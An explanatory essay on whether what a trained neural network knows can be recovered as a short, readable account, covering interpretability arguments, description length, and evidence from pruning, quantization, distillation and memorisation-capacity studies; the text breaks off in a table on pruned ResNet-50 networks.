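# Can what a trained model knows be recovered as a short, readable scientific account?

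## What would it mean to recover what a trained model knows?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. It might take a photograph, coded as a grid of brightness values, and produce a label. Or it might take text, also coded as numbers, and produce a probability for each word that could come next. The programmer chooses the operations and their order, but a procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model of the kind behind chatbots has billions or even trillions of them. "Knowledge" is the usual shorthand for the information that training has put into the parameters and that the outputs depend on.

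Researchers disagree about whether anyone can recover a trained model's knowledge in a form that a person could read and use, such as a law, a formula, a short program or a theory. The disagreement is hard to follow unless we are clear about what such an account would describe, and how well.

### How training fills the parameters

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits the whole process into 200 lines of Python. The program trains a tiny language model, with 4,192 parameters, on about 32,000 first names. The parameters start as small random numbers. The program takes one name, say "emma", and at each position the network assigns a probability to each of 27 symbols that could come next: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that actually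 came next, averaged over the name. The loss would be 0 if the network always gave the right symbol a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The program then uses calculus to work out, for each of the 4,192 parameters, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next name. After 1,000 such steps, the loss has fallen from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 11. The model now produces invented names such as "kamon" and "karai". Nobody wrote code about vowels or how names tend to end, so whatever the model has learned about them is in the 4,192 parameters. Karpathy writes, "The parameters are the knowledge of the model."

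Large models are trained in the same way, but they predict the next word instead of the next letter, over trillions of repetitions. Anyone who has the finished model can read every parameter and record what every component does on a given input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron. It adds that even with this access, the numbers do not amount to an explanation, because they are little help in predicting the model's response to a new prompt.

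### Recipe, parameters and behaviour

A description of a trained model could be about its recipe, its trained parameters or its input-output behaviour. The recipe consists of the architecture (which operations, in which order), the objective (the loss that training lowers), the learning rule (how each step changes the parameters) and the data. The input-output behaviour is the full table of what the model returns for every possible input. In *Hyper-Representations*, a thesis on large populations of trained networks, Schürholt (2024) similarly groups the ways of studying a model by whether they examine its behaviour on data, the settings that generated it, or its weights.

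The recipe and the random starting numbers together fix the parameters, which in turn fix the behaviour. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that an architecture plus its weights fully specifies what a network does on all possible inputs. These relations don't hold in reverse. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameter list but leaves the behaviour exactly the same. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogue this and other such symmetries in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Two training runs from different random starts can also end at quite different weights, and Schürholt treats it as an open question whether such models have learned qualitatively different things.

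A short account of one of the three is therefore not necessarily a short account of another. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) base their argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* on this difference. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow those lines fairly easily. The trained network, however, consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording have a complete description of it, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

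The recipe looks this short only because the count leaves out the data. The parameters of *microgpt* take up 134,144 bits at 32 bits each, while the list of names it trains on takes up about 800,000, assuming 5 bits a letter and five letters a name. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the same difficulty for theories of sight. Describing a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule is compact, but the description may also have to include all of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which such networks train.

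### A network that has learned the law of fall

Suppose someone drops a ball repeatedly, records how far it has fallen after various times up to three seconds, and trains a network on the measurements. The network has 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies the time by one parameter, adds another, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by a third parameter. The network then adds up the 1,000 results and one final constant, so it has 3,001 parameters. The graph of its output against time is a chain of straight pieces with up to 1,000 bends, so it can follow the measurements very closely.

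A physics student would write s = ½gt², where s is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Between zero and three seconds, the formula and a well-trained network give practically the same distances. Almost everyone would agree that the formula is what the network has learned, in a form people can read. The formula meets four demands, which are best considered separately because an account can meet some and fail others.

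It is short. It contains one measured number where the network has 3,001.

The account is also readable, which doesn't follow from its being short. *Deductron* (2018) gives a small example, a network whose weights came from a random search. Each row of weights has half a dozen values, all 1, 0 or −1. Some rows translate directly into a logical formula such as "this input and not that one". In other runs, the search ended on rows whose simple formula is hard to see, or that match no such formula. A reader may learn nothing even from a list of numbers this short. Readability also depends on the reader, since s = ½gt² is no use to someone who doesn't know algebra.

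An account should be faithful to the model, which can mean either that it gives the same outputs or that it describes the computation the model actually performs. In the falling-ball example, the formula isn't faithful in the second sense, because it squares the time and the network never squares anything. It is faithful in the first sense only over the range where there were measurements. Past its last bend, the network's graph continues in a straight line. If that bend is near three seconds, the network's answer for six seconds is about 132 metres, whereas the formula gives 176. The formula is the better account of how bodies fall, but someone who has to predict what this network will do, perhaps because a machine depends on it, needs an account that includes the straight line.

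Finally, someone can use the account to predict new cases or rebuild the model. The formula is enough to write down a working network without any training. The network's bends are 0.003 seconds apart, starting at zero. The first unit adds 0.0147 metres per second to the slope, and each later unit adds 0.0294. This network stays within about a hundredth of a millimetre of the formula over the three seconds. Lillicrap and Kording have this kind of use in mind when they imagine an intermediate language in which a programmer could build a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, with no learning procedure. In 2019, they did not think that anyone had such a language.

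Readability is now further complicated because the reader need not be a person. A 2026 report by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, described in Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), claims that large language models can interpret and modify the raw weights of other networks, given as plain text. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the claim about interpreting weights with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, and image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude named CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of vehicles and animals, as the training data of one classifier, with 90% confidence. Ahmed then rearranged the classifier's outputs out of their usual order. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it labeled them as if they were in the usual order, and every label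 was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so thoroughly that the classifier did no better than chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45%.

These results come mostly from single runs of one model that couldn't run code or the classifier, and Ahmed does not claim to have refuted the original report. But they show why fluency is a poor test of an account. Claude's descriptions were short and easy to read, and a reader who couldn't check them against the classifier would have had little reason to doubt them. Even a machine that read weights perfectly would not settle the question, because it would still have to explain its findings to a person.

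### Measuring length in bits

"Short" needs a unit. The description length of a thing is the number of bits, zeros and ones, that it takes to write the thing down in a fixed language. Consider a million repetitions of "01" and, next to it, the record of a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In Python, programs that print them would look like this, with all million digits written out in the lower one:

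```
print("01" * 1000000)
print("0110100010111...")
```

The program for the repetitions has 21 characters, or 168 bits at 8 bits a character, and it prints two million digits. The program for the coin flips is as long as the flips themselves. Packing eight flips into each character shortens it to roughly a million bits, but it almost certainly can't get much shorter, because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. Of all possible records of a million flips, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program that saves even 20 bits.

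The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. The choice of programming language matters little for large objects, because a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits. More seriously, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Compressing an object gives an upper bound on its complexity, but failing to compress it further doesn't prove that no shorter program exists. The shortest program may also be unintelligible, because the definition doesn't require it to be readable.

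A model's raw description length can be measured by its file size. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports that a language model with 27 billion parameters takes up 55.6 gigabytes, a little over 16 bits per parameter, and that a reduced version takes up 16.8 gigabytes, about 5 bits per parameter. Printed as text at 3,000 characters a page, the reduced version would fill about 5.6 million pages, far more than a person could read or hold in mind.

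But a raw length can overstate what a model knows. The falling-ball network takes up 96,032 bits at 32 bits per parameter. Its 1,000 units could be put in any order without changing the network's outputs, so about 8,500 of those bits record only their order. The formula shows that most of the remaining bits are unnecessary too, at least for the three seconds of data.

Engineers shrink networks in several ways, mainly to make them cheaper and faster to run. Pruning deletes parameters while trying to preserve performance. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, as in the 16.8-gigabyte file. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If a shrunken network performs as well as the original, its size is an upper limit on the bits needed for that performance, but it is still a list of numbers and no easier to read.

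### The strong and the weak forms of the question

The strong form of the question is whether everything a model knows can be written as one text that a person can read. The text would have to cover every input and let someone rebuild the model's performance without its parameters or training data. Such a text exists for the falling ball, and it is one line plus a note about the straight piece at the end. Nobody has written one for a large language model. A proof that nobody could would settle the strong form of the question but leave weaker forms open.

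An account might explain only part of a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its parameters and internal activity, routinely seek accounts of this kind. Goodfire, a company in this field, splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces and reports that it can recover small subnetworks responsible for specific behaviours. An account of one such subnetwork might be short and entirely faithful without explaining the rest of the model.

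Another option is to accept an approximation. "Vowels and consonants tend to alternate" would presumably beat chance at predicting the letters in Karpathy's list of names, and it is far shorter than a list of the model's 4,192 parameters. The usefulness of such an account depends on how much of the model's performance it leaves out, so a claim to have found one means little without that figure. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits data or a model's outputs, makes the same trade-off between length and error.

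The least demanding goal is to recover only the principles of a learning system. Lillicrap and Kording propose dividing the description of such a system into compact principles, which people can understand, and data, which perhaps nobody can compress. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule are principles, and each fits into a few equations. An account of these principles is useful because it lets engineers build the next system and change it on purpose. But it probably doesn't recover anything the model knows, because the same 200 lines of *microgpt* would produce a model that knew about towns if they were run on a list of towns.

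## Why might no short account exist?

Lillicrap and Kording expect a broadly capable network to have no compact description. They don't number their steps, but the argument is roughly this:

1. People have a meaningful understanding of a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. Most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, and the world is full of particulars that no general rule supplies.
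3. Attempts to compress networks have stopped at sizes that are still large, and the compressed networks are no more readable than the originals.
4. A system that does many things as well as people do is harder to compress than a system that does only one of them.

So a network with broad, human-like abilities probably can't be compressed into anything a person could understand.

They demand compactness because of their experience with training code, which is short and which they do understand. They accept that someone may find a way to reason about systems that aren't compact, but know of nobody who has.

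Lillicrap and Kording's example of a particular is the balloon. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a description of what people know about balloons has to list them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. The total depends heavily on that guess. It would be 300 kilobytes at ten bytes per category and 30 gigabytes at one megabyte. They still expect short accounts where the world is simple, as with the reflex that turns our eyes to compensate for head movements.

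By 2019, according to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters. The compressed networks were not understandable in any meaningful sense, and neither were much simpler networks that classify handwritten digits.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the long tail

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording say that a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and nobody knows a compact way to judge who is ahead in a given position. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success. Unbeatable play would need so many rules that we can't know the number. The rules are also heavy-tailed, which means that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest generally still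 contain a lot of information about how to play better.

They support this by counting games. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and perhaps 10^1600 that are reasonably likely to occur. A rule that excluded half of the likely games would hardly help, since it would take about 5,300 such halvings to leave a single game. But this count is a poor guide to how long a winning strategy has to be. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet one rule covers all of them: the player writes the size of each heap in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of ones in every column. The case for Go's long tail therefore depends on the failure of all those books.

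A short account can miss most of what the rules contribute when there is a long tail of less useful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that perfect play needs a million rules and that the k-th most useful rule contributes an amount proportional to 1/k, so the hundredth contributes a hundredth as much as the first. The first 100 rules together contribute about 5.19 times as much as the first rule alone, and all million contribute about 14.39 times as much, so the first 100 supply about 36% of the total. The table compares this with a steeper decline, in which the k-th rule contributes in proportion to 1/k².

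| Rules known, out of a million | Share of the total if contributions fall as 1/k | Share if they fall as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 100 | 36% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |

With the slower decline, getting 90% of the total would require learning roughly 237,000 rules. With the steeper one, ten would be more than enough. Both games have a million rules, so how good a short account can be depends on how quickly the rules become less useful. Nobody has measured this for Go, and real rules probably interact instead of adding up. But if the decline is slow, accepting an approximation doesn't help much. Lillicrap and Kording say that more compressed systems tend to perform poorly in complex domains and so don't avoid the problem.

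### Why a network might not be like a gas

Physicists have very successfully described systems with far too many parts to list. A litre of air contains about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how it will respond to being heated or squeezed. Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a similar middle level, and one could hope for the same with artificial networks.

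Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy with a gas fails for complicated tasks. The atoms of a gas are identical, so swapping two of them doesn't change its pressure, and constant collisions soon erase any trace of where an atom was heading. In a brain, each cell may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as birth. A trained network resembles the brain in this respect, since swapping two arbitrary weights will usually change what the network does.

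A compact description can exist even when the parts aren't interchangeable. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose pattern of connections confines its activity to six dimensions. At any moment, six numbers determine the activity of all 5,000 neurons, although each neuron can combine the six in its own proportions. Calculating every neuron's activity also requires those proportions, which are 30,000 numbers, far fewer than the 25 million possible connections. However, this network is linear, meaning that its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and no linear network could play Go or tell a cat from a dog.

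Lillicrap and Kording also give a reply that doesn't depend on exchangeability. If nobody can describe an environment compactly, then no compact model can perform well in it, at any level of description. They accept that a lossy middle-level model might still be useful, for instance to predict eye movements. But their reply depends on the claim that the environment has no compact description, which the balloon example is supposed to establish.

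### Sutton on the contents of minds

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on how machines learn by trial and error, made a similar claim four months earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power always end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

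Sutton then concludes more broadly that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because these belong to an endlessly complex outside world. He says they should instead build only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

The history is good evidence that people can't write down enough of what they know to build a strong system by hand. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could extract a short account from a system that has already learned, which is a different task. Sutton also mentions an exception to his own advice. Modern vision networks still use convolution, which engineers have kept because it works. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, based on a simple assumption about space,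 that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears.

### Does understanding have to be compact?

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, test the link between understanding and compression with the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would have taught nobody anything about the planets, so compression isn't sufficient for understanding.

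Understanding might still require compression. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld characterises understanding as compression, but Queloz and Beckmann think this confuses understanding with one of its effects. On their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which lets someone predict things they would otherwise have to store separately. How far people compress depends partly on the limits of their memory and partly on their need to show others that they understand something, often in a short conversation, and to teach it. An AI system trained only to predict doesn't need to do either, and may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for anyone to read.

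If they are right, Lillicrap and Kording are wrong to say that all understanding must be compact. But a recovered account of what a model knows must still be compact, because it has to be taught to people. The only question is how compact. Medical students learn anatomy from textbooks of more than a thousand pages, and few people would say this means anatomists don't understand the body.

By this standard, the compressed ImageNet networks were not especially long. At 32 bits each, 100,000 parameters take up 400,000 bytes, or about 133 pages of text at 3,000 characters a page. A 133-page book that explained how to tell ImageNet's thousand kinds of object apart would be a great success. These networks fall short because they are unreadable, and making them ten times smaller would not necessarily change that.

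### What a failure to compress can show

An ordinary compression program reduces a file of the first million decimal digits of π to a little over 400,000 bytes, about what a million random digits require. But a program of a few hundred characters can calculate all the digits. The compression program can't shrink the file further because it relies on repeated strings and on some digits being more common than others, and the digits of π have no useful patterns of that kind.

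The figure of 100,000 parameters has the same weakness. It reflects how far engineers had got by 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite a possible exception. The engineers were also mostly looking for smaller networks, so their results are weak evidence about other forms of description, such as a program written in terms of fur, wheels and windows.

Still, if many people use very different methods and all get stuck at descriptions of about the same size, that is some evidence against a much shorter one, though it never rules one out. Anyone who believes a short account exists should at least be able to suggest what form it would take and why existing methods would miss it.

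Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They point out that many things that seemed impossible have turned out to be possible, and that understanding an ImageNet network could be one of them. It might also be impossible, in which case they would like researchers to look for a proof. Another possibility is that superhuman AI systems could understand such networks even though people never can. For now, they recommend studying how networks learn.

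The step from narrow systems to broad ones is safer. If someone had a short account of a system that both plays Go well and recognises objects, a reader could skip the part about objects and have a short account of how to play Go well. So if no such account of Go exists, no system that plays Go equally well has a short account, whatever else it can do. But someone still has to show that at least one narrow task has no short account.

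### The encyclopedia and its organisation

No short summary of a thirty-volume encyclopedia can preserve its facts. Nobody could work out the population of Lima in 1950 from a page of general principles. But one page can explain how the encyclopedia is organised: entries are in alphabetical order, biographies begin with dates of birth and death, and cross-references lead to other entries. A reader of that page would know how to find any fact in the encyclopedia and how to add new ones.

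A trained network might similarly contain a huge number of stored facts and comparatively simple machinery for finding and combining the relevant ones. The balloon example would then show that the facts take a lot of space, but not that the machinery does. A description of the machinery wouldn't meet the strong form of the question, since nobody could rebuild the model's performance from it without the facts. But it could tell us how the model arrives at its answers, which Lillicrap and Kording say they can't explain.

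This reply has two problems. First, nothing in training requires a network to keep facts separate from their organisation, as the editors of an encyclopedia deliberately do, so the same weights could both store facts and process them. Second, the machinery could be a large collection of special cases, each with its own exceptions.

Go raises a second problem. A Go network doesn't need to know anything about balloons or Lima, because good play follows entirely from the rules of the game, which fit on a page. In principle, a short program could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation, but it would never finish. Playing well at a practical speed may take a vast number of rules, even though none of them would be facts about the wider world. Separating facts from machinery therefore deals with the balloons but not with Go.

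### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability implicitly assume that Lillicrap and Kording are wrong, at least about the machinery. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is roughly the claim that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise to cases they haven't seen before, given plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The strong form covers everything important for the behaviour of such a network, and the weak form covers most of it. The claim is only that understandable explanations exist, so finding them could still take a great deal of work.

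What a model knows could not be recovered as a short, readable account if the model relied on many "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms however hard they tried. Concepts that are merely unfamiliar don't count, because people can learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the truth of the principle, but their paper does contain some considerations in its favour. One is that a network can generalise only if it has picked up structure in its data, and structure makes data compressible. For instance, a single equation and the starting conditions reproduce every later position of an ideal pendulum. This is a good reason to think that a generalising network has a description shorter than its data. But a description can be much shorter than the data and still be unreadable, as the parameters of a large language model are.

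They also adapt an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Putnam thought it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well without being at least approximately true. Likewise, it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without representing real features of the world, so there is something real inside the network for researchers to find. But if the world is as complicated as Sutton thinks, an accurate representation of it could be just as complicated.

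The principle also has a parallel in computer science. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a theory in which some intelligences can similarly explain any other intelligence of the same class. But simulation doesn't require understanding. A person with a pencil could carry out the arithmetic of a 27-billion-parameter language model. At one multiplication a second, producing the probabilities for a single next word would take more than 850 years, and the person would have learned nothing about why some words were more likely than others.

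The most direct support comes from small networks in which researchers have found algorithms, such as one for modular arithmetic, which we use to add hours on a clock. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, however, that models may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and that explaining these may reveal little about how the models generalise. They also admit that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do, so no general method can find explanations that are ideal for every purpose. They add that an explanation of a model's smallest parts may not lead to one at a more useful level, and that an explanation of a model may not be enough to explain a larger system that contains it, such as a group of interacting AI agents.

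They leave the central terms undefined as well, and ask other researchers to formalise the principle before trying to prove it. The principle applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", but they don't say what that class is or how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. They suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but this allows almost any length. If the length in characters were the square root of the number of parameters, an explanation of a 27-billion-parameter model would fill about 55 pages. If it were the number of parameters to the power 0.9, which also grows more slowly, it would fill about 800,000 pages.

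Since the principle is about algorithms that generalise, it is compatible with much of what Lillicrap and Kording say about balloons. The conflict is over networks like those that play Go, which handle positions they have never seen and so can't be relying on memorised answers alone. Optimists about these networks have to think either that a few of the rules are far more useful than the rest or that a few learnable ideas generate most of the rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no evidence that either is true of Go, and Lillicrap and Kording have little evidence against either except that nobody has managed to write the book.

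## How far can a trained network be shrunk, and what is lost?

Lillicrap and Kording's one piece of evidence from networks themselves was that, in 2019, engineers couldn't readily compress image recognisers below about 100,000 parameters. Engineers have kept compressing networks since, mostly language models and mostly to save memory. The sizes they reach set an upper limit on how much information a given level of performance requires. Compression also shows which parts of a model's knowledge are lost when there isn't room for everything.

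### Deleting parameters

The usual way to prune a network is to delete the parameters closest to zero, because multiplying by a tiny number adds little to the result. This still does some damage, so the engineer trains the remaining parameters to repair it before pruning again. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, did this with ResNet-50, a widely used image recogniser, removing 20% of the remaining parameters in each round. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the parameters were left and the network was as accurate as before. With 10% left, accuracy was one percentage point lower, and it fell faster with further pruning.

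Pruning saves less space than these percentages suggest, because the file also has to record which parameters remain. If 10% of the parameters remain and each takes 16 bits, they use 1.6 bits per original parameter. Recording their positions adds about 0.47 bits per original parameter, unless the positions follow a pattern. The file is then about 7.7 times smaller rather than ten times smaller.

Pruning a large trained network usually works better than training a small one from the start, though the latter is simpler. O'Neill's (2020) survey of neural network compression describes experiments in which large networks, pruned to as little as a tenth of their parameters, consistently beat networks that were small from the start. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a small network can succeed if its parameters start at the right values. They pruned a trained network, reset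 the remaining parameters to their values at the start of training, and trained the smaller network again. It could match the original. They called their explanation the lottery ticket hypothesis, because a larger network is more likely to contain a small network with good starting values, just as a larger pile of tickets is more likely to contain a winner. If they are right, many of the parameters help the network to learn but aren't needed to hold what it has learned.

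### Rounding parameters

Quantization saves space by storing parameters as small integers. For example, the parameters 0.31, −0.62, 0.04 and −0.25 can share a scale of 0.3. Dividing them by the scale gives about 1.03, −2.07, 0.13 and −0.83, which round to 1, −2, 0 and −1. If −2, −1, 0 and 1 are the only values allowed, each integer needs only two bits. To run the model, the computer multiplies the integers by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.60, 0 and −0.30.

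Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, use one 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters, so a two-bit parameter really takes up 2.125 bits. Rounding every parameter to the nearest allowed value does too much damage at this size, so they give more bits to the layers where rounding errors matter most and choose the rounded values together so that the errors partly cancel. They then train the scales, and sometimes the rounded values too, to make the small model imitate the original.

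According to Sukthanker and Cameron, this kind of rounding is already close to lossless above three bits per parameter. At about two bits, they shrank a 14-billion-parameter language model from 29.5 gigabytes to 3.74. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 97.5% to 94.8%.

How much a model seems to lose when it is shrunk depends heavily on the test. When Sukthanker and Cameron left out some steps of their method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its average on seven question-answering tests stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, but its score on MATH-500 fell from 43% to between 28% and 37%. A mathematics problem requires a long chain of reasoning, so small errors have more chances to derail it than in the question-answering tests, which check one short answer at a time. Size labels can also mislead. Some popular "2-bit" versions of the same model take up between 2.8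 and 3.6 bits per parameter because they store the most sensitive parts more precisely.

Parameters can be stored in even fewer bits if they are rounded during training. The computer calculates the model's outputs from the rounded parameters but applies each correction to unrounded copies. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare three models that take up roughly the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits, and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that required writing out answers.

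They also fitted a formula for how much a P-bit parameter is worth relative to one of unlimited precision: 1 − e^(−P/3.32). The formula gives 0.99 for a 16-bit parameter and 0.31 for a 1-bit parameter, which takes up 1.25 bits including its share of the scale. The 1-bit parameter is therefore worth about a third as much as the 16-bit one but takes up about a thirteenth of the space, so most of the bits in an ordinary model file add little. However, the fit comes from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters and fairly little training data, and those bits could matter more in models trained on more text. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether networks lose much below six bits, and Maskey and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences in testing.

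### Training a smaller model

In distillation, an engineer runs a large model on many inputs, records the probability it gives each possible output, and trains a smaller model to match them. The probabilities carry more information than the right answers alone. If the large model gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a husky and a 25% chance of being a malamute, the small model also learns that the two breeds look alike.

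In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how small a model can be and still perform as well as a larger one. They trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match the scores of each of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They defined a model's capability density as this estimate divided by its actual number of parameters. The highest density among the models doubled about every 3.3 months. For instance, a model with 2.4 billion parameters released in February 2024 matched one with 7 billion released four months earlier.

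This trend presumably came from better data and training. Compressing finished models doesn't explain it, because Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the originals. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because after five years at the same rate, a model with about 24,000 parameters could match one with 7 billion.

The densing law may never have applied to facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked many models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. But among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, while Li calculates that the densing law would predict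 1.29. Over a similar period, models of a fixed size gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require more reasoning.

Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Some of the link between size and score therefore comes from how Li chose the questions. SimpleQA, another test of facts, shows the same lack of progress at a fixed size, but Li had only ten models to compare on it.

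The general idea is still plausible. Nobody can work out a museum's founding year from other knowledge, and picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits. But a method for solving equations may have a much shorter form than the one a model learned first. So the balloon argument is fairly sound for isolated facts, but we can infer much less from the size of today's models about how much room their skills need.

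### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training it on invented facts. They wrote biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Because they had chosen these attributes themselves, they knew how much information there was to learn. A birth date carries about 16 bits, and all of a person's attributes together carry about 48. After training the model, they used its errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must contain to recall the facts as well as it does.

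Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 2,048, so each symbol carried 11 bits and the whole string carried 704. Suppose a trained model gives each correct next symbol a probability of one half. Anyone who has the model can then encode the string in 64 bits, so the model must have memorised the other 640.

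As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. That is equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Across models, the limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the size of the file let a model memorise only 9% more.

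Several differences could explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. Random strings contain nothing to learn but the strings themselves, whereas the biographies were in English and their wording kept changing, so the models had to learn to extract the facts and attach them to names. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. At the limit for the 6.86-million-parameter model, each string would have come up more than 50,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training their models beyond 1,000 repetitions would help much.

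The number of bits stored per parameter varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows the method of Morris and colleagues, reports only about 0.8 for a different family of small models. All of these figures are lower limits on capacity, because better training might fit more in.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues think that earlier researchers underestimated capacity for this reason (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). They tuned the training of small models very thoroughly and looked for the smallest one that could recall every fact in a random list of up to 49,920. The necessary width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each word, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

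The facts must take up more room than this slow growth accounts for, because random facts can't fit into fewer bits than it takes to list them. Each model also has a table with one row of numbers for every person, place or relation in the facts. Basareh and colleagues count this table separately, and it gets longer as they add facts. If the rest of the network grows this slowly, most of the information in a sufficiently long list has to be in the table.

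The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 could hold 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. At 3,000 characters a page, that is between about 670,000 and 1.2 million pages. The parameters themselves take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. According to Morris and colleagues, the model's training text came to around 7 terabytes, so even the higher capacity is only about 0.05% of that text.

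These are estimates of how much such a model could memorise under ideal conditions, and it may have memorised much less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk in the training text reduces a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, that capacity fell by a factor of 20.

### What goes first

A network's overall accuracy may hide how pruning, the removal of parameters, has changed its output on particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning. For each of the 50,000 test images, they compared the most common label from the 30 pruned networks with the most common label from 30 unpruned networks.

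| Change to the networks | Average accuracy | Images with a different usual label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
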